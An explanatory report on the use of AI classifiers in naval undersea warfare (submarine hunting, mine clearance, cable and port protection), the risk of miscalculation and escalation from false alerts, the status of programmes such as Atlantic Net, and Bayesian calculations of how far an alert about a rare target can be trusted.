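# Naval AI for submarine hunting, mine clearance and seabed protection, and the risk of miscalculation

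## Undersea warfare, machine perception and miscalculation

Undersea warfare covers what navies do to find, hide, attack and protect submarines, mines, cables, pipelines and a growing number of uncrewed submersibles. In peacetime, most of this work is watching. Sensors collect sounds and images, and people sort through them to find the small part that matters. Navies now want software to do much of the sorting because their sensors produce more data than their trained people can go through. The software is usually a classifier, a neural network that engineers train on labelled examples to assign new sounds or sonar images to categories such as tanker, submarine, mine or rock.

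A navy that mistakes a fishing boat for a submarine, or a carelessly dragged anchor for sabotage, may respond to a threat that does not exist. Both the quality of the software and how well people know that quality therefore matter.

### The five tasks

Anti-submarine warfare is finding, tracking and, in war, attacking submarines. Propellers, engines and pumps make noise, and each type of submarine has its own mix of sounds. Passive sonar picks up that noise without sending anything out. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives a submarine's direction and distance even if it is quiet. *How is sound used to find submarines?*, from DOSITS, an educational website on ocean acoustics, gives a range of tens of kilometres for the active sonars that warships use for tracking and hundreds for low-frequency surveillance sonars. Aircraft extend the search by dropping sonobuoys,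 floating sensors that radio back what they pick up.

An active sonar pulse reveals the hunter's position to the submarine. *Sonar Provides “Window to the World” for Submariners, Captain Says* (Ohab, 2009) reports that Jeffrey Currer, then head of the US Navy's Undersea Surveillance Branch, gave this as the reason the Navy mostly listens. But in material defending active sonar against concerns about marine mammals, the Navy also argues that listening alone no longer finds the newest submarines.

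Mine countermeasures consist of finding, identifying and disposing of sea mines, or proving that a route is free of them. A sonar survey finds objects of roughly the right size and shape, a diver or a vehicle with a camera inspects them, and a charge destroys any that are mines. *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare* (2026), from NATO's maritime research centre, CMRE, describes the work as difficult, slow and very dangerous. It gives the example of USS *Princeton*, a two-year-old ship worth $2 billion, which a mine costing a few tens of thousands of dollars put out of the Gulf War in 1991. Uncrewed vehicles keep people out of the minefield, but no search finds everything. The chance that mines remain after clearance is called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide how much of it a tanker captain should accept.

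Listening from the seabed began in the early 1950s, when the US Navy laid arrays of hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the continental shelf and connected them to stations ashore. According to an estimate reported by DOSITS, by the early 1980s this network, SOSUS, could locate a Soviet missile submarine to within about 93 kilometres. That is precise enough to tell an aircraft where to start searching. At its height SOSUS employed about 4,000 people at 20 sites, according to *Atlantic Bastion*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute analysis of Britain's plan for a new sensor network in the North Atlantic. A larger network today would need either the people to run it or a substitute for them.

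Protecting cables and pipelines often means watching for suspicious behaviour by ordinary merchant ships. Ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but a crew can switch the broadcast off or falsify it. Software can flag tracks that make little commercial sense, such as a ship that slows down over a cable or goes silent near one. Peter Roberts, a defence academic at the University of Exeter, told the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on Undersea Activity* (2026) that finding a ship that has gone silent takes a specific effort each time, and that nobody makes that effort regularly. A cable may also lie away from its charted position because it drifts as it sinks from the laying ship. Roberts said the error can be about 2 kilometres.

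Perimeter defence means detecting and stopping air, surface or underwater intruders close to a ship, port, base or installation. Drones have made it urgent. In December 2025 Ukraine attacked a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the Black Sea with an underwater drone, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*. Defenders have much less time than in a submarine hunt, which can last days. A drone boat at 40 knots covers the last two kilometres to its target in about a minute and a half.

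### Why the sea is hard to observe

Water absorbs light and radio within a short distance, so longer-range sensing under water relies on sound, which seldom travels in a straight line. Sound travels faster as temperature, salinity and pressure rise, and its path bends towards water where it travels more slowly (Tomczak, 1996). In the deep ocean at middle latitudes, the slowest layer is about 1,000 metres down. Low-frequency sound that starts near that depth keeps bending back towards it and can travel very far. Nearer the surface, bending creates a shadow zone below the well-mixed surface layer, which sound from that layer cannot enter. Sound paths work in both directions, so a hydrophone in the surface layer cannot pick up a submarine in the shadow zone.

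Sound is harder to predict in coastal water. In summer the sun warms the top of the sea and leaves the bottom cold, so sound from a source near the seabed bends back down, strikes the bottom repeatedly and fades quickly. In winter, wind and waves mix the water, and sound runs straight until it bounces off the surface or the seabed. A single bang then reaches the receiver several times, by different paths. DOSITS's *How does sound travel in shallow water?* adds that uncertainty about the properties of the seabed makes prediction harder still. The same vessel at the same distance can sound different in January and in July, so recordings from one season and place may be poor training data for a model used in another.

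Some analysts expect more sensors and better computing to expose submarines. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute told O'Connor that growing fleets of underwater drones will make the seabed more transparent over time. The witnesses before the Defence Committee doubted that this would happen in the open ocean. Roberts said it would take billions of hydrophones at every depth, though the number was more a figure of speech than an estimate. John Aitken, a retired submariner who now works for the sonar maker Thales, added that a warming Atlantic will shorten detection ranges. Brett Phaneuf, whose company builds large uncrewed submarines and who might gain from the opposite view, agreed that sensors will not make the ocean transparent. The two sides may be talking about different waters, since Roberts also mentioned a NASA experiment in which layered sensors detected everything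 in a small patch of coastal sea.

The same physics limits communication with an uncrewed underwater vehicle, a submersible without crew that follows remote commands or its own software. Wifi and ordinary radio fade out within centimetres underwater, according to *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, 2025). *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) gives a longer range for radio and light, but still only tens of metres. Acoustic links reach tens of kilometres, but they carry just 1 to 10 kilobits a second and the signal travels at 1.5 kilometres a second. An operator 30 kilometres away waits 40 seconds for a reply. A one-megabyte sonar image would take between 13 minutes and more than two hours to arrive, if the link held, and shadow zones interrupt links. In practice, the recordings stay in the vehicle's memory until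 somebody retrieves the vehicle, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs*.

Durrant and colleagues describe small research vehicles that leave a human operator little control. The vehicles send 28 bytes at a time, enough for position, depth and a status code. The operator can follow these reports, but the only order they can give for now is to abort. For weapons, "human in the loop" has the stricter meaning that a person must approve each use of force. Over a link like this one, that person would have very little information on which to base the decision.

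### From contact to decision

When an array on the seabed picks up a faint hum, the receiver compares the hum's strength with the background noise. If the ratio passes a threshold, the hum becomes a contact, which is a detection that might be of interest but has not yet been identified. Someone has to choose that threshold. According to Pacific Battleship's *Lesson 1 Introduction to Sonar* (2026), setting it too low causes many false alarms, and setting it too high makes the system miss real targets.

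The next step is classification, which people did by ear and eye for decades. Currer told Ohab that a sonar operator needs a year to learn the equipment, another to become proficient and four more to become a master. Operators use libraries of recorded sounds so that they know what breaking ice normally sounds like and can notice when something else is breaking it. This is the first step where AI is used. A classifier trained on such a library assigns the hum to a category and attaches a confidence score.

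The second is triage, the ranking of contacts by how soon a person should look at them. Aitken told the Defence Committee that he would want the software to mark one contact as a merchant ship, with a stated level of confidence, so that the operator can leave it for later, and to move the contact it cannot identify to the top. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, algorithms would sort the data this way under the British plan before it goes to a naval operations centre ashore. If the hum ranks high enough, a watch officer there receives an alert. The officer can listen to the recording, compare it with AIS tracks, or ask for an aircraft to drop sonobuoys. A commander decides on anything more forceful.

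Under this arrangement, people look closely at the contacts that the software flags and little, or not at all, at the ones it sets aside. The human reviewer can therefore catch false alarms, such as a trawler classified as a submarine, but will probably never hear about a submarine that the software misclassified and set aside.

AI has to do more on a vehicle that is out of contact with its operators. Defense Daily's *Mine Countermeasure Systems Need To Be Self-Contained, Have Onboard Data Analysis* reports that US Navy officers want future mine-hunting vehicles to analyse and identify mines on board without conferring with headquarters. They also want a single vehicle to handle every step from detection to engagement. With that design, the software may identify and engage an object before anyone ashore knows it exists.

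Engineers describe the performance of such a chain with two measures. Detection probability is the share of real targets the system reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts it reports as targets. Lowering the threshold for reporting a contact raises both, so either figure means little without the other. How likely an alert is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all contacts that are real targets, which engineers cannot change. Off a busy coast, nearly every contact is a merchant ship, a fishing boat, a whale or a piece of seabed, so even a system that rarely mistakes one of these for a target can produce mostly false alerts.

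### Miscalculation and escalation

Miscalculation is a response based on a wrong belief about what happened, what a rival intends or what a system can do. A government might blame a foreign crew for damage to a cable that a current pushed against a rock. It might mistake a survey vessel's work for preparation for an attack, or send a ship through a channel because it trusts an inadequate mine search.

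A miscalculation does not always lead to escalation, which the RAND monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* defines as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and a government sometimes does not know its own until someone has crossed it.

Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in charge ordered, such as a navigation error, a mechanical failure, a strike on a misidentified target, or a unit misunderstanding its instructions. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

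Inadvertent escalation starts when one side deliberately does something without knowing that it crosses a line the other side has drawn. The best-known warning about this came in the 1980s, when the political scientist Barry Posen argued that in a conventional war NATO would attack Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic and suppress Soviet air-defence radars as part of ordinary operations. Soviet leaders might see that they were losing their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and feel pressure to use them while they still could.

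The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better equipment, procedures and training make accidents rarer, but they do not prevent harm from an order that everyone carries out correctly. Preventing that requires each side to learn where the other's thresholds lie, and threats do not deter an opponent who does not realise it has a choice.

A false alert from a classifier fits neither type neatly. A commander who acts on it escalates on purpose, but on false information. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that a deliberate response to a false report resembles accidental escalation in some ways. This mixed case may be the most important one for AI at sea, because everyone can follow the rules after the alert and the outcome can still be a mistake.

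CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, which reviewed past operations, found that uncrewed vehicles can make both accidental and inadvertent escalation more likely, because they malfunction and states have not settled what one may do to another's vehicle. It found that they can also make escalation less likely, because a commander with no lives at stake can wait. Roberts went further, telling the Defence Committee that nobody goes to war over a destroyed drone, but he accepted members' objection that a drone can kill people.

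### Who has to judge a system's quality

Three parties have to form a view of the same system, and they have very different evidence to go on.

The navy that owns the system needs data from trials against realistic targets in realistic water, with misses counted as carefully as hits, but it may not have them. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported for fiscal 2025 that it could not determine how effective the Littoral Combat Ship's mine-hunting equipment is. The Navy had put two of the equipment's main components into service in fiscal 2016 without the usual initial operational testing, and data from their use in the fleet did not make up for the missing tests.

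That gap also affects the commander. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, operational test data inform crews about the performance they can expect and commanders about their options. But even good test data give only an average, and the commander needs to know how far to trust a particular alert from a particular sensor in the current water conditions. A confidence score helps only if someone has checked it against outcomes and found, for example, that about nine in ten contacts marked "90 per cent submarine" were submarines. Too little trust is also dangerous, because an officer who has chased ten false alerts may ignore the next one even if it is real.

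A rival cannot see a system's test reports or record of alerts, so it has to judge the system from claims and behaviour. China paraded two very large underwater drones in September 2025, and Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that there is "no real way to know" whether China's underwater drones are operational or a form of misdirection. Russia has the same difficulty judging Britain's Atlantic Bastion. The United States kept the purpose of SOSUS secret until 1991, whereas the British government has announced Atlantic Bastion publicly, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks this openness helps it to deter. But Roberts told the Defence Committee, also in public, that the plan so far rests on "promises and vapourware". A planner in Moscow who believes the announcement may fear for missile submarines that are in fact safe, while one who believes Roberts may send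 a submarine into water where the British can track it, if the network turns out to work.

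## What programmes and sea trials show about which systems come first

Contracts, budgets and trials can at least show which of these systems exist. Navies use a few of them every day, have tried others at sea for days or weeks, and have only announced the rest. This gives a rough order of which systems come first, partly because governments talk more freely about surveillance systems than about those that attack.

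### Guns and mine hunters already in service

The oldest automated defence at sea is the close-in gun, a warship's last protection against a missile that has got past its other defences. The US Navy first installed its version, Phalanx, in 1980, with a radar and a six-barrelled cannon on a single mount. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in about seven seconds, which is too little time for an officer to assess a radar track and give an order. In its automatic mode, Phalanx searches for objects, tracks them, classifies them as threats or not, fires and checks whether it hit. The crew only decides whether to switch that mode on. Phalanx uses fixed rules about speed and heading and does not need a neural network. The rules work tolerably well because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship as fast as a missile. Russia, China and the Netherlands built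 similar guns, and navies have kept them despite accidents.

Uncrewed mine hunting is also well established. Roberts told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the Royal Navy has used autonomous mine-hunting equipment since the 1990s, and that a new recruit can be controlling it within nine months. He rated Britain ahead of everyone else, but the fleet is small. Michelle Scrogham, a member of the committee, said one of the Navy's two remotely operated mine-hunting vehicles had been out for repair for some time. Roberts said the Navy was taking a "capability holiday", going without while it saved for new equipment. Phaneuf said Britain buys its mine-searching vehicles from the United States, Germany and other countries, and has very few that can go the last hundred feet and destroy a mine.

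"Autonomous" here mostly means that the vehicle steers itself. Recognising a mine in the sonar images it brings back is a separate problem, which the US Navy is working on in Project AMMO. Mine-hunting drones were nevertheless already in use in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. The British-led Nordic Warden operation has also used software to score suspicious ships near cables since January 2025.

### The sonar trials of 2026

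In July 2026 the US Navy tested AI on underwater sounds during RIMPAC, a multinational exercise near Hawaii. As Peck (2026) describes in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys and fed the sounds to SensorMAX, Lockheed Martin software that helped the crews identify targets. When a new target appeared, operators on the ground labelled its sound, retrained the model on it and sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link.

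Lockheed says that retraining takes less than five minutes and that a crew can follow up to eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as with older equipment. These figures measure how much work the system gets through, not how often it was right. Peck does not report the detection probability, the false alarm rate, the number of submarines or their distance from the sonobuoys.

Fast retraining is useful against a submarine nobody has recorded before, but if an operator labels a trawler as a submarine, the mistake could within minutes reach every aircraft that takes the update. Retraining on a handful of new recordings can also make a neural network worse at recognising sounds it used to know, and a five-minute cycle leaves little time to check for that. An automatic test against a fixed library of old recordings would catch some of these errors. Whether SensorMAX runs such a test matters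 more for its reliability than the number of feeds it can handle.

Larger aircraft should get similar software. In December 2023 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced that they would put common algorithms on their P-8 patrol aircraft to process data from each other's sonobuoys. The work falls under the second part of their AUKUS security pact, which covers advanced technology. Al Carns, a British defence minister, later confirmed to Parliament that they were "working together on an algorithm to support Maritime Patrol Aircraft processing systems", the UK Defence Journal reported, but he gave no test results or date for putting it into service.

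Doing this jointly makes sense because recordings of submarines are scarce. Roberts told the Defence Committee that Britain already shares its library of ocean sounds with certain allies. But three air forces and navies running the same model would be prone to the same errors.

Another exercise, Lanternfish, dealt with underwater drones. Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech* (2026) describes it as a test by the British, Australian and US navies. The most detailed account is a press release from a participant, the US defence company Anduril, published in Seapower as *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026). A drone moved through a channel, where a light passive sonar called Sea Spear detected it and passed the track to Seabed Sentry, Anduril's device on the sea floor. Anduril's Lattice software combined that track with others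 and sent the picture to the US Navy's command system. Seconds later, an operator in the Navy's Unmanned Operations Center saw the drone on a screen and could act against it.

Anduril calls this an "operator-free alert system". A person still decides how to respond to an alert, but no longer helps decide whether to raise it. Aitken wanted the operator to examine uncertain contacts and judge what they were, whereas at Lanternfish the operator learned of the drone only after the software had classified it.

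Anduril's release shows that equipment from different makers could pass a track to the Navy's system without custom software. This matters because getting usable data to people in time is a common difficulty. Joe Wolfel, whose company Terradepth also took part, made the same point in Seapower's *Terradepth Supports US Navy Exercise with Ocean Data Integration* (2026).

The release offers much weaker evidence on detection. Anduril says Sea Spear "consistently" detected, tracked and classified medium and large drones, but gives no figures for detections, ranges or false alarms. It argues that the main danger to ports is swarms of small, cheap drones, and that finding those takes a different mix of sensors and faster processing. It mentions sensors that can detect small drones, but reports consistent results only for the larger ones.

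ThayerMahan (2026), another company at the exercise, announced that it had detected, tracked and classified all the underwater drones. The significance of a perfect score depends on the number of attempts. A system that misses one drone in four still has about a 6 per cent chance of catching ten out of ten, so ten passes without a miss would not rule out that miss rate with much confidence, but a hundred would. A harbour master would first notice false alarms, such as those set off by a seal or a passing motorboat, and neither result would measure how often they occur.

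Naval Today's *Ultra Maritime tests autonomous technology for counter-UUV and ASW* (2026) describes how Ultra Maritime, the maker of Sea Spear, also tested a two-step method. The passive sonar detected a drone, and an active sonobuoy then fixed its position. The sonobuoy's pulse reveals the defender's position, but a port's position is already known, which is one reason perimeter defence is an easier place to start than the open ocean. This account also relies on the company's statements and gives no performance figures.

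### Atlantic Net, from announcement to contract

Atlantic Net, the first phase of Atlantic Bastion, is a much larger project than software for a helicopter. It will cover waters in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, which Russian submarines cross on their way from their northern bases to the open Atlantic. The October 2025 tender notice, quoted in Naval News' *UK Takes First Acquisition Steps for Atlantic Net ASW ISR Capability* (2025), sets out a "contractor-owned, contractor-operated, naval oversight" model, in which a company owns and runs the sensors and vehicles and sells the Royal Navy information about what is under the water. Steve Prest, a retired commodore, told Forces News for *Atlantic Net* that few navies contract out the search for submarines, and that the contractor could be the first to provide this service.

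This arrangement affects how well the Navy can judge what it is buying. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, algorithms will sort the data before naval analysts see them, so the analysts would need the contractor's raw recordings to find what the software wrongly set aside. The Navy could also send one of its own submarines through the area unannounced and see whether an alert arrives. No public document shows whether the contract provides for access to the recordings or for such tests.

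Spending so far is modest. When the Royal Navy (2025) launched Atlantic Bastion in December 2025, it put the ministry and industry's combined early spending at £14 million, with about £4 of private money for every £1 of public money. If that ratio applies to the whole sum, the public share was roughly £2.8 million. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, told Parliament in March 2026, in *Unmanned Marine Systems*, that the ministry had cut 26 bidding consortia to five and spent another £5.6 million developing their proposals. In *UK set to decide Atlantic Net mission partner*, Scott (2026) cites industry sources who said the five were led by Anduril, Babcock, Helsing, TKMS and "Ocean Affinity", almost certainly Ocean Infinity.

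Ocean Infinity won the contract to set up the Royal Navy's "Atlantic Net" submarine-hunting system. Its background is in robotic seabed surveys for civilian customers. It has 14 vessels of its own, but their part in the network was still undefined when The Maritime Executive's *Royal Navy Picks Ocean Infinity to Set Up "Atlantic Net" Sub-Hunting System* (2026) appeared. News reports usually value the contract at £90 million, but the Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026) calls it a framework that will "pave the way for" that investment.

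The dates have moved. In September 2025 General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, aimed to have the first sensors in the water in 2026, and the launch statement gave the same date. When an MP asked for a list of what would be deployed, Pollard (2025), in *Navy*, named no system, citing the need to keep the competition fair. In February 2026 another MP asked when the experimental stage would end, and Carns (2026), in *Navy*, gave no date. By April the aim was to have a first service by the end of the year. In July the Ministry of Defence's *Navy* (2026) still described the programme as in development and gave no date for full operation.

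In November Pollard said the network would become operational in 2027 (Schuler, 2026, *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*). Jenkins said it would go live "within months" (Allison, 2026, *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months*). Forces News gives the most specific timetable, though not an official one, with a minimum usable capability in September 2027 and three times the area by February 2028. This timetable is about nine months later than the April aim. The delay is not long for a defence programme, and Pollard puts the path from concept to service at two years, about half the usual time.

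The equipment known to have been in the water by late 2026 was there for demonstrations. Over four months the Royal Navy (2026) tried commercially available seabed listening devices, robot boats towing arrays of hydrophones, gliders, acoustic floats and aerial drones carrying sonobuoys. Its published account includes no detection ranges or error rates. Navy Leaders' *Underwater Surveillance Tech To The Fore As Royal Navy Forges Ahead* reports that one participant, ACUA Ocean, said its boat could work in seas that forced others back to port. The company was comparing itself with its competitors, but rough seas are a real problem. Aitken told the Defence Committee that the North Sea is too rough most of the time to launch and support such vehicles.

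Aitken, Roberts and Phaneuf all had doubts about Atlantic Bastion when they gave evidence in February 2026. Roberts said the plan was not even based on an experiment yet. He overstated this, since trials were already under way, but he was right that the Navy had announced the network before it knew what the equipment could do. Aitken liked the concept but worried that it depends on several unproven technologies all working ("you've got to roll sixes"). He also thought Russian submarines might go around the network through the Arctic. Phaneuf expected a working system in five or six years. His forecast and the official date may both be right, because a minimum capability in a small area is much less than a barrier across the North Atlantic.

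Aitken's main technical concern was power. The size of an uncrewed vehicle limits its battery, and the battery limits how far it can detect, how much it can process and how often it can communicate. Running a classifier on board takes energy that the vehicle could use to listen for longer, so a better algorithm helps only if it also uses less energy. If the vehicle sends its recordings ashore instead, it has to come up towards the surface, and may struggle to get back down if it has little power.

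Roberts also asked what purpose the network would serve if the American reinforcements it is meant to protect were no longer coming to Europe. Aitken answered that it would also help stop Russian submarines from reaching the open Atlantic, where they become very hard to find.

### Orca and the programmes of other navies

The US Navy's Orca, an uncrewed submarine about 25 metres long built by Boeing, shows how badly a large vehicle's schedule can slip. The Navy wanted it mainly to lay mines covertly. In September 2022 GAO reported that Orca was at least three years late and at least $242 million, or 64 per cent, over its original cost estimate. Phaneuf told the Defence Committee that Boeing had since quit because it was losing money on a fixed-price contract, and that the United States was about to cancel the programme. He builds competing vehicles, so his account needs confirmation from Boeing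 or the Navy. He also complained that the United States tries to build underwater vehicles that do everything, spends billions and gets no usable capability.

China publishes little that outsiders can check. Peck mentions Chinese media claims that researchers have built AI that combines sonobuoy data with water temperature and salinity, but these claims are about research and don't show that the equipment is in service. Phaneuf called China's work on uncrewed vehicles fast but "a little bit opaque". Aitken described a much simpler Chinese surveillance network in which fishing crews use satellite phones to tell officials when they think they have seen something.

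Russia's best-known uncrewed system is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Roberts called it Vladimir Putin's personal project, and Putin announced a test in October 2025. Roberts also said that the first task of GUGI, Russia's directorate for deep-sea research, is to protect Russia's own seabed infrastructure, and its second is to strike other countries'.

Phaneuf named Japan and the United States as the countries doing best at researching, testing and producing underwater vehicles. Japan's defence budget for fiscal 2026 includes about 100 billion yen for SHIELD, a coastal defence system of many uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles, some of them for attack. The Dutch defence ministry has made a smaller and more conventional purchase. It ordered towed sonar arrays in containers that fit on many kinds of ship, crewed or not, according to Marine Technology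 News' *OPTICS11 Expands OptiArray Product Line* (2026), which mentions no AI in the order.

### A ranking by maturity

The table ranks the applications by how far their adoption had progressed by early December 2026. A high rank does not mean a system is accurate, because a system can be in service for years without anyone publishing how often it is wrong.

| Application | Stage | Example | Main gap in the public evidence |
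|---|---|---|---|
| Automated close-in guns | In service for over four decades | Phalanx | How crews use the automatic mode |
| Uncrewed mine hunting | In service since the 1990s | Royal Navy vehicles | How well software recognises mines |
| Scoring ships near cables | In service since January 2025 | Nordic Warden | How many warnings were correct |
| Identifying sounds from sonobuoys | Tried at sea; joint algorithm in development | SensorMAX, AUKUS | Detection probability and false alarm rate |
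| Automatic alerts about underwater drones | Tried at sea | Lanternfish | Number of attempts, false alarms, results for small drones |
| Ocean surveillance network | Framework signed, first service due in 2027 | Atlantic Net | Any measured performance |
| Very large uncrewed submarines | Late or planned | Orca, Britain's Type 93 | Endurance and reliability |
| Weapons linked to the surveillance network | Announced | Later phases of Atlantic Bastion | Who would approve an attack, and on what information |

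Two of the rankings are debatable. SensorMAX ranks above the Lanternfish systems because it worked with helicopters and sonobuoys that the US Navy already uses, but no order has been published for either. In January 2026 Pollard told Parliament, in *Seabed*, that Britain had placed no contract for Seabed Sentry. Very large uncrewed submarines are also hard to place as a group, because Phaneuf's company alone has built several. Their ranking reflects the lack of a proven role in a fleet.

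### Why watching and guarding tend to come first

Apart from the guns, the systems near the top mostly search, sort or warn. One explanation is that this work is long and dull. A listening network has to run day and night, even though submarines rarely pass, and software is an obvious way to get through the recordings. That explanation fits SensorMAX and the triage in Atlantic Net well. But software reduces the need for staff less than it seems to. Phaneuf told the Defence Committee that uncrewed fleets need engineers, technicians and programmers in place of sailors, and that Britain is running short of these specialists faster than it is running short of machines.

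Keeping crews out of danger best explains why mine hunting came first. It does not explain SensorMAX, because the crew stays in the helicopter. It is also not enough to get a system into service on time, since Orca carries no crew and still came years late.

A third reason is that a person can often check an alert before anyone acts on it, so a mistake does less harm. A submarine hunt usually leaves time for this check, and navies seem to have automated watching in such cases. Close-in guns are automatic because there is no time to check, and this seems to be the general pattern for automated shooting.

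Underwater drones in a harbour fall between the two. At 5 knots, a drone takes about 13 minutes to cover two kilometres, long enough for an officer to listen to the recording and call the harbour office. If the sonar first detects it at 200 metres, the officer has a little over a minute. In its release, Anduril argues for responses "at machine speed" and against defences "built around humans". That argument is somewhat persuasive for a small drone detected late, but it would be easier to accept if Anduril had published a false alarm rate.

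Defensive systems are also easier to justify to voters and allies. The British announcement of November 2026 is mostly about protecting cables, energy supplies and jobs. The need for public support affects what governments publish as well as what they build. When the committee asked about British uncrewed systems, Aitken cut the answer short because the details were classified. A ranking made from public records would miss secret weapons programmes, so surveillance systems may look further ahead of attack systems than they are.

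The number of new things that have to work at once can explain much of the order in which systems arrive. SensorMAX needed new software on existing aircraft. Mine-hunting vehicles are small and work close to a ship or port that can recharge and repair them. Phalanx draws its power from the ship, and its targets are fast and easy to distinguish. Atlantic Net needs new software and vehicles, long endurance, and communications across rough, deep water. Orca needed a new kind of submarine. This also explains why Ukraine could attack a submarine in the Black Sea with an underwater drone before any navy had an AI listening network across an ocean. The distances were short, the target was in a known place, and Ukraine was at war and could accept failures.

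Programmes are also starting to combine surveillance with attack. In its launch statement, the Royal Navy described Atlantic Bastion as "more lethal" and said AI-powered acoustic detection would feed a "digital targeting web", a network that connects sensors to weapons so that commanders can strike faster. Its account of the 2026 demonstrations lists "lethality capabilities" alongside sensors. Barton (2026), in *UK testing industry platforms as part of Hybrid Navy*, calls the planned result a "sensor and effector network", where an effector is usually a weapon. Scott reports that the Type 93, the very large uncrewed submarine planned for a later phase, could carry weapons as well as sensors. Lockheed advertises SensorMAX as a way to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The Navy has not said how many uncrewed vessels it wants, according to the UK Defence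 Journal's *No numbers yet on plan for new Atlantic drone ships*.

In the first phase of Atlantic Net, alerts go to naval analysts, and any attack would come from a crewed ship, submarine or aircraft. The programmes and trials don't show that software will soon decide to fire on submarines. But once the sensors are in place and connected to weapons, a navy could give people less time to check an alert mainly by changing software and orders, which can be much faster than building a new fleet.

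## Calculating how far an alert about a rare target can be trusted

How much checking an alert needs depends on how likely it is to be true, and a short formula gives that likelihood.

### Bayes' rule applied to alerts

Call the base rate *b*, the detection probability *d* and the false alarm rate *f*. Of every *N* contacts, *bN* are real targets, and the system reports *dbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it reports *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives:

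chance that an alert is true = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

In this example, which uses round numbers and describes no real system, one contact in 10,000 is a foreign submarine. The software detects 90 per cent of these submarines and wrongly reports 1 per cent of other contacts as submarines. On average, 10,000 contacts then produce 0.9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so under 1 per cent of alerts are true. The table shows the effect of improving either rate alone.

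| Version of the example | True alerts per 10,000 contacts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Detection probability of 100% | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| False alarm rate of 0.009% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

Even perfect detection would barely make an alert more trustworthy, because only one of the 10,000 contacts is a real target and the false alarm rate applies to the other 9,999. Overall accuracy, a common laboratory measure for classifiers, is even less informative, because software that never raised an alert would classify 99.99 per cent of these contacts correctly.

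The same problem affects software that watches computer networks for intruders. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten of the day's million log entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries if two-thirds of its alarms were to be true. Axelsson also cited research on control rooms in power stations, factories and large ships, which suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. If that holds for sonar, even the performance in the last row of the table is not good enough.

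A false alarm rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026), which studies detecting submarine reactors by the particles they emit, points out that even a small chance of error per test leads to frequent false alerts when there are many tests a day. A detector that runs one independent test a minute, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each time, has a 76 per cent chance of at least one false alert a day.

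A high base rate can also make a system with many false alarms useful. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes software for spotting drone boats disguised as ordinary vessels, with alarm cutoffs chosen to flag 5 per cent of harmless encounters. That is more than 500 times the false-alarm rate in the last row of the table. But if one approaching boat in 20 were an attacker, as might happen off a port under siege, and the software detected 90 per cent of them, about half its alerts would be true.

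Even a system that seldom raises an alert can be wrong most of the times it does. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that when targets are extremely rare, alerts stop being believable before false alarms become frequent. Suppose a seabed array gives one false alert a year and a foreign submarine passes once in ten years. The array's operators would probably think well of it, but only about 8 per cent of its alerts would be true.

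### How much testing it takes to prove a rate

A navy that wants to show a detection probability above 90 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, needs 29 successes in 29 independent encounters. If the true probability were only 90 per cent, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 29, which is just under 5 per cent. If the system misses once, the navy needs 45 successes in 46 encounters.

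Even a system that detects 95 per cent of submarines would pass this test, 29 encounters without a miss, less than a quarter of the time. The encounters also have to be with the right kind of submarine, and rivals will not provide theirs for testing. A navy can use its own submarines, an ally's or old recordings, but it then has to assume that the software performs as well against the submarines it was bought to find. Twenty-nine passes by one submarine in one afternoon don't count as 29 independent encounters either, because the water and the machinery noise hardly change between them.

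Combining trials from different places does not solve this. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) uses the same statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to test software that recommends courses of action. It does not calculate a bound from results pooled across scenarios, because the chance of failure differs between them. Similarly, 15 detections in the summer Mediterranean and 14 in the winter Norwegian Sea do not prove a 90 per cent detection rate in either sea.

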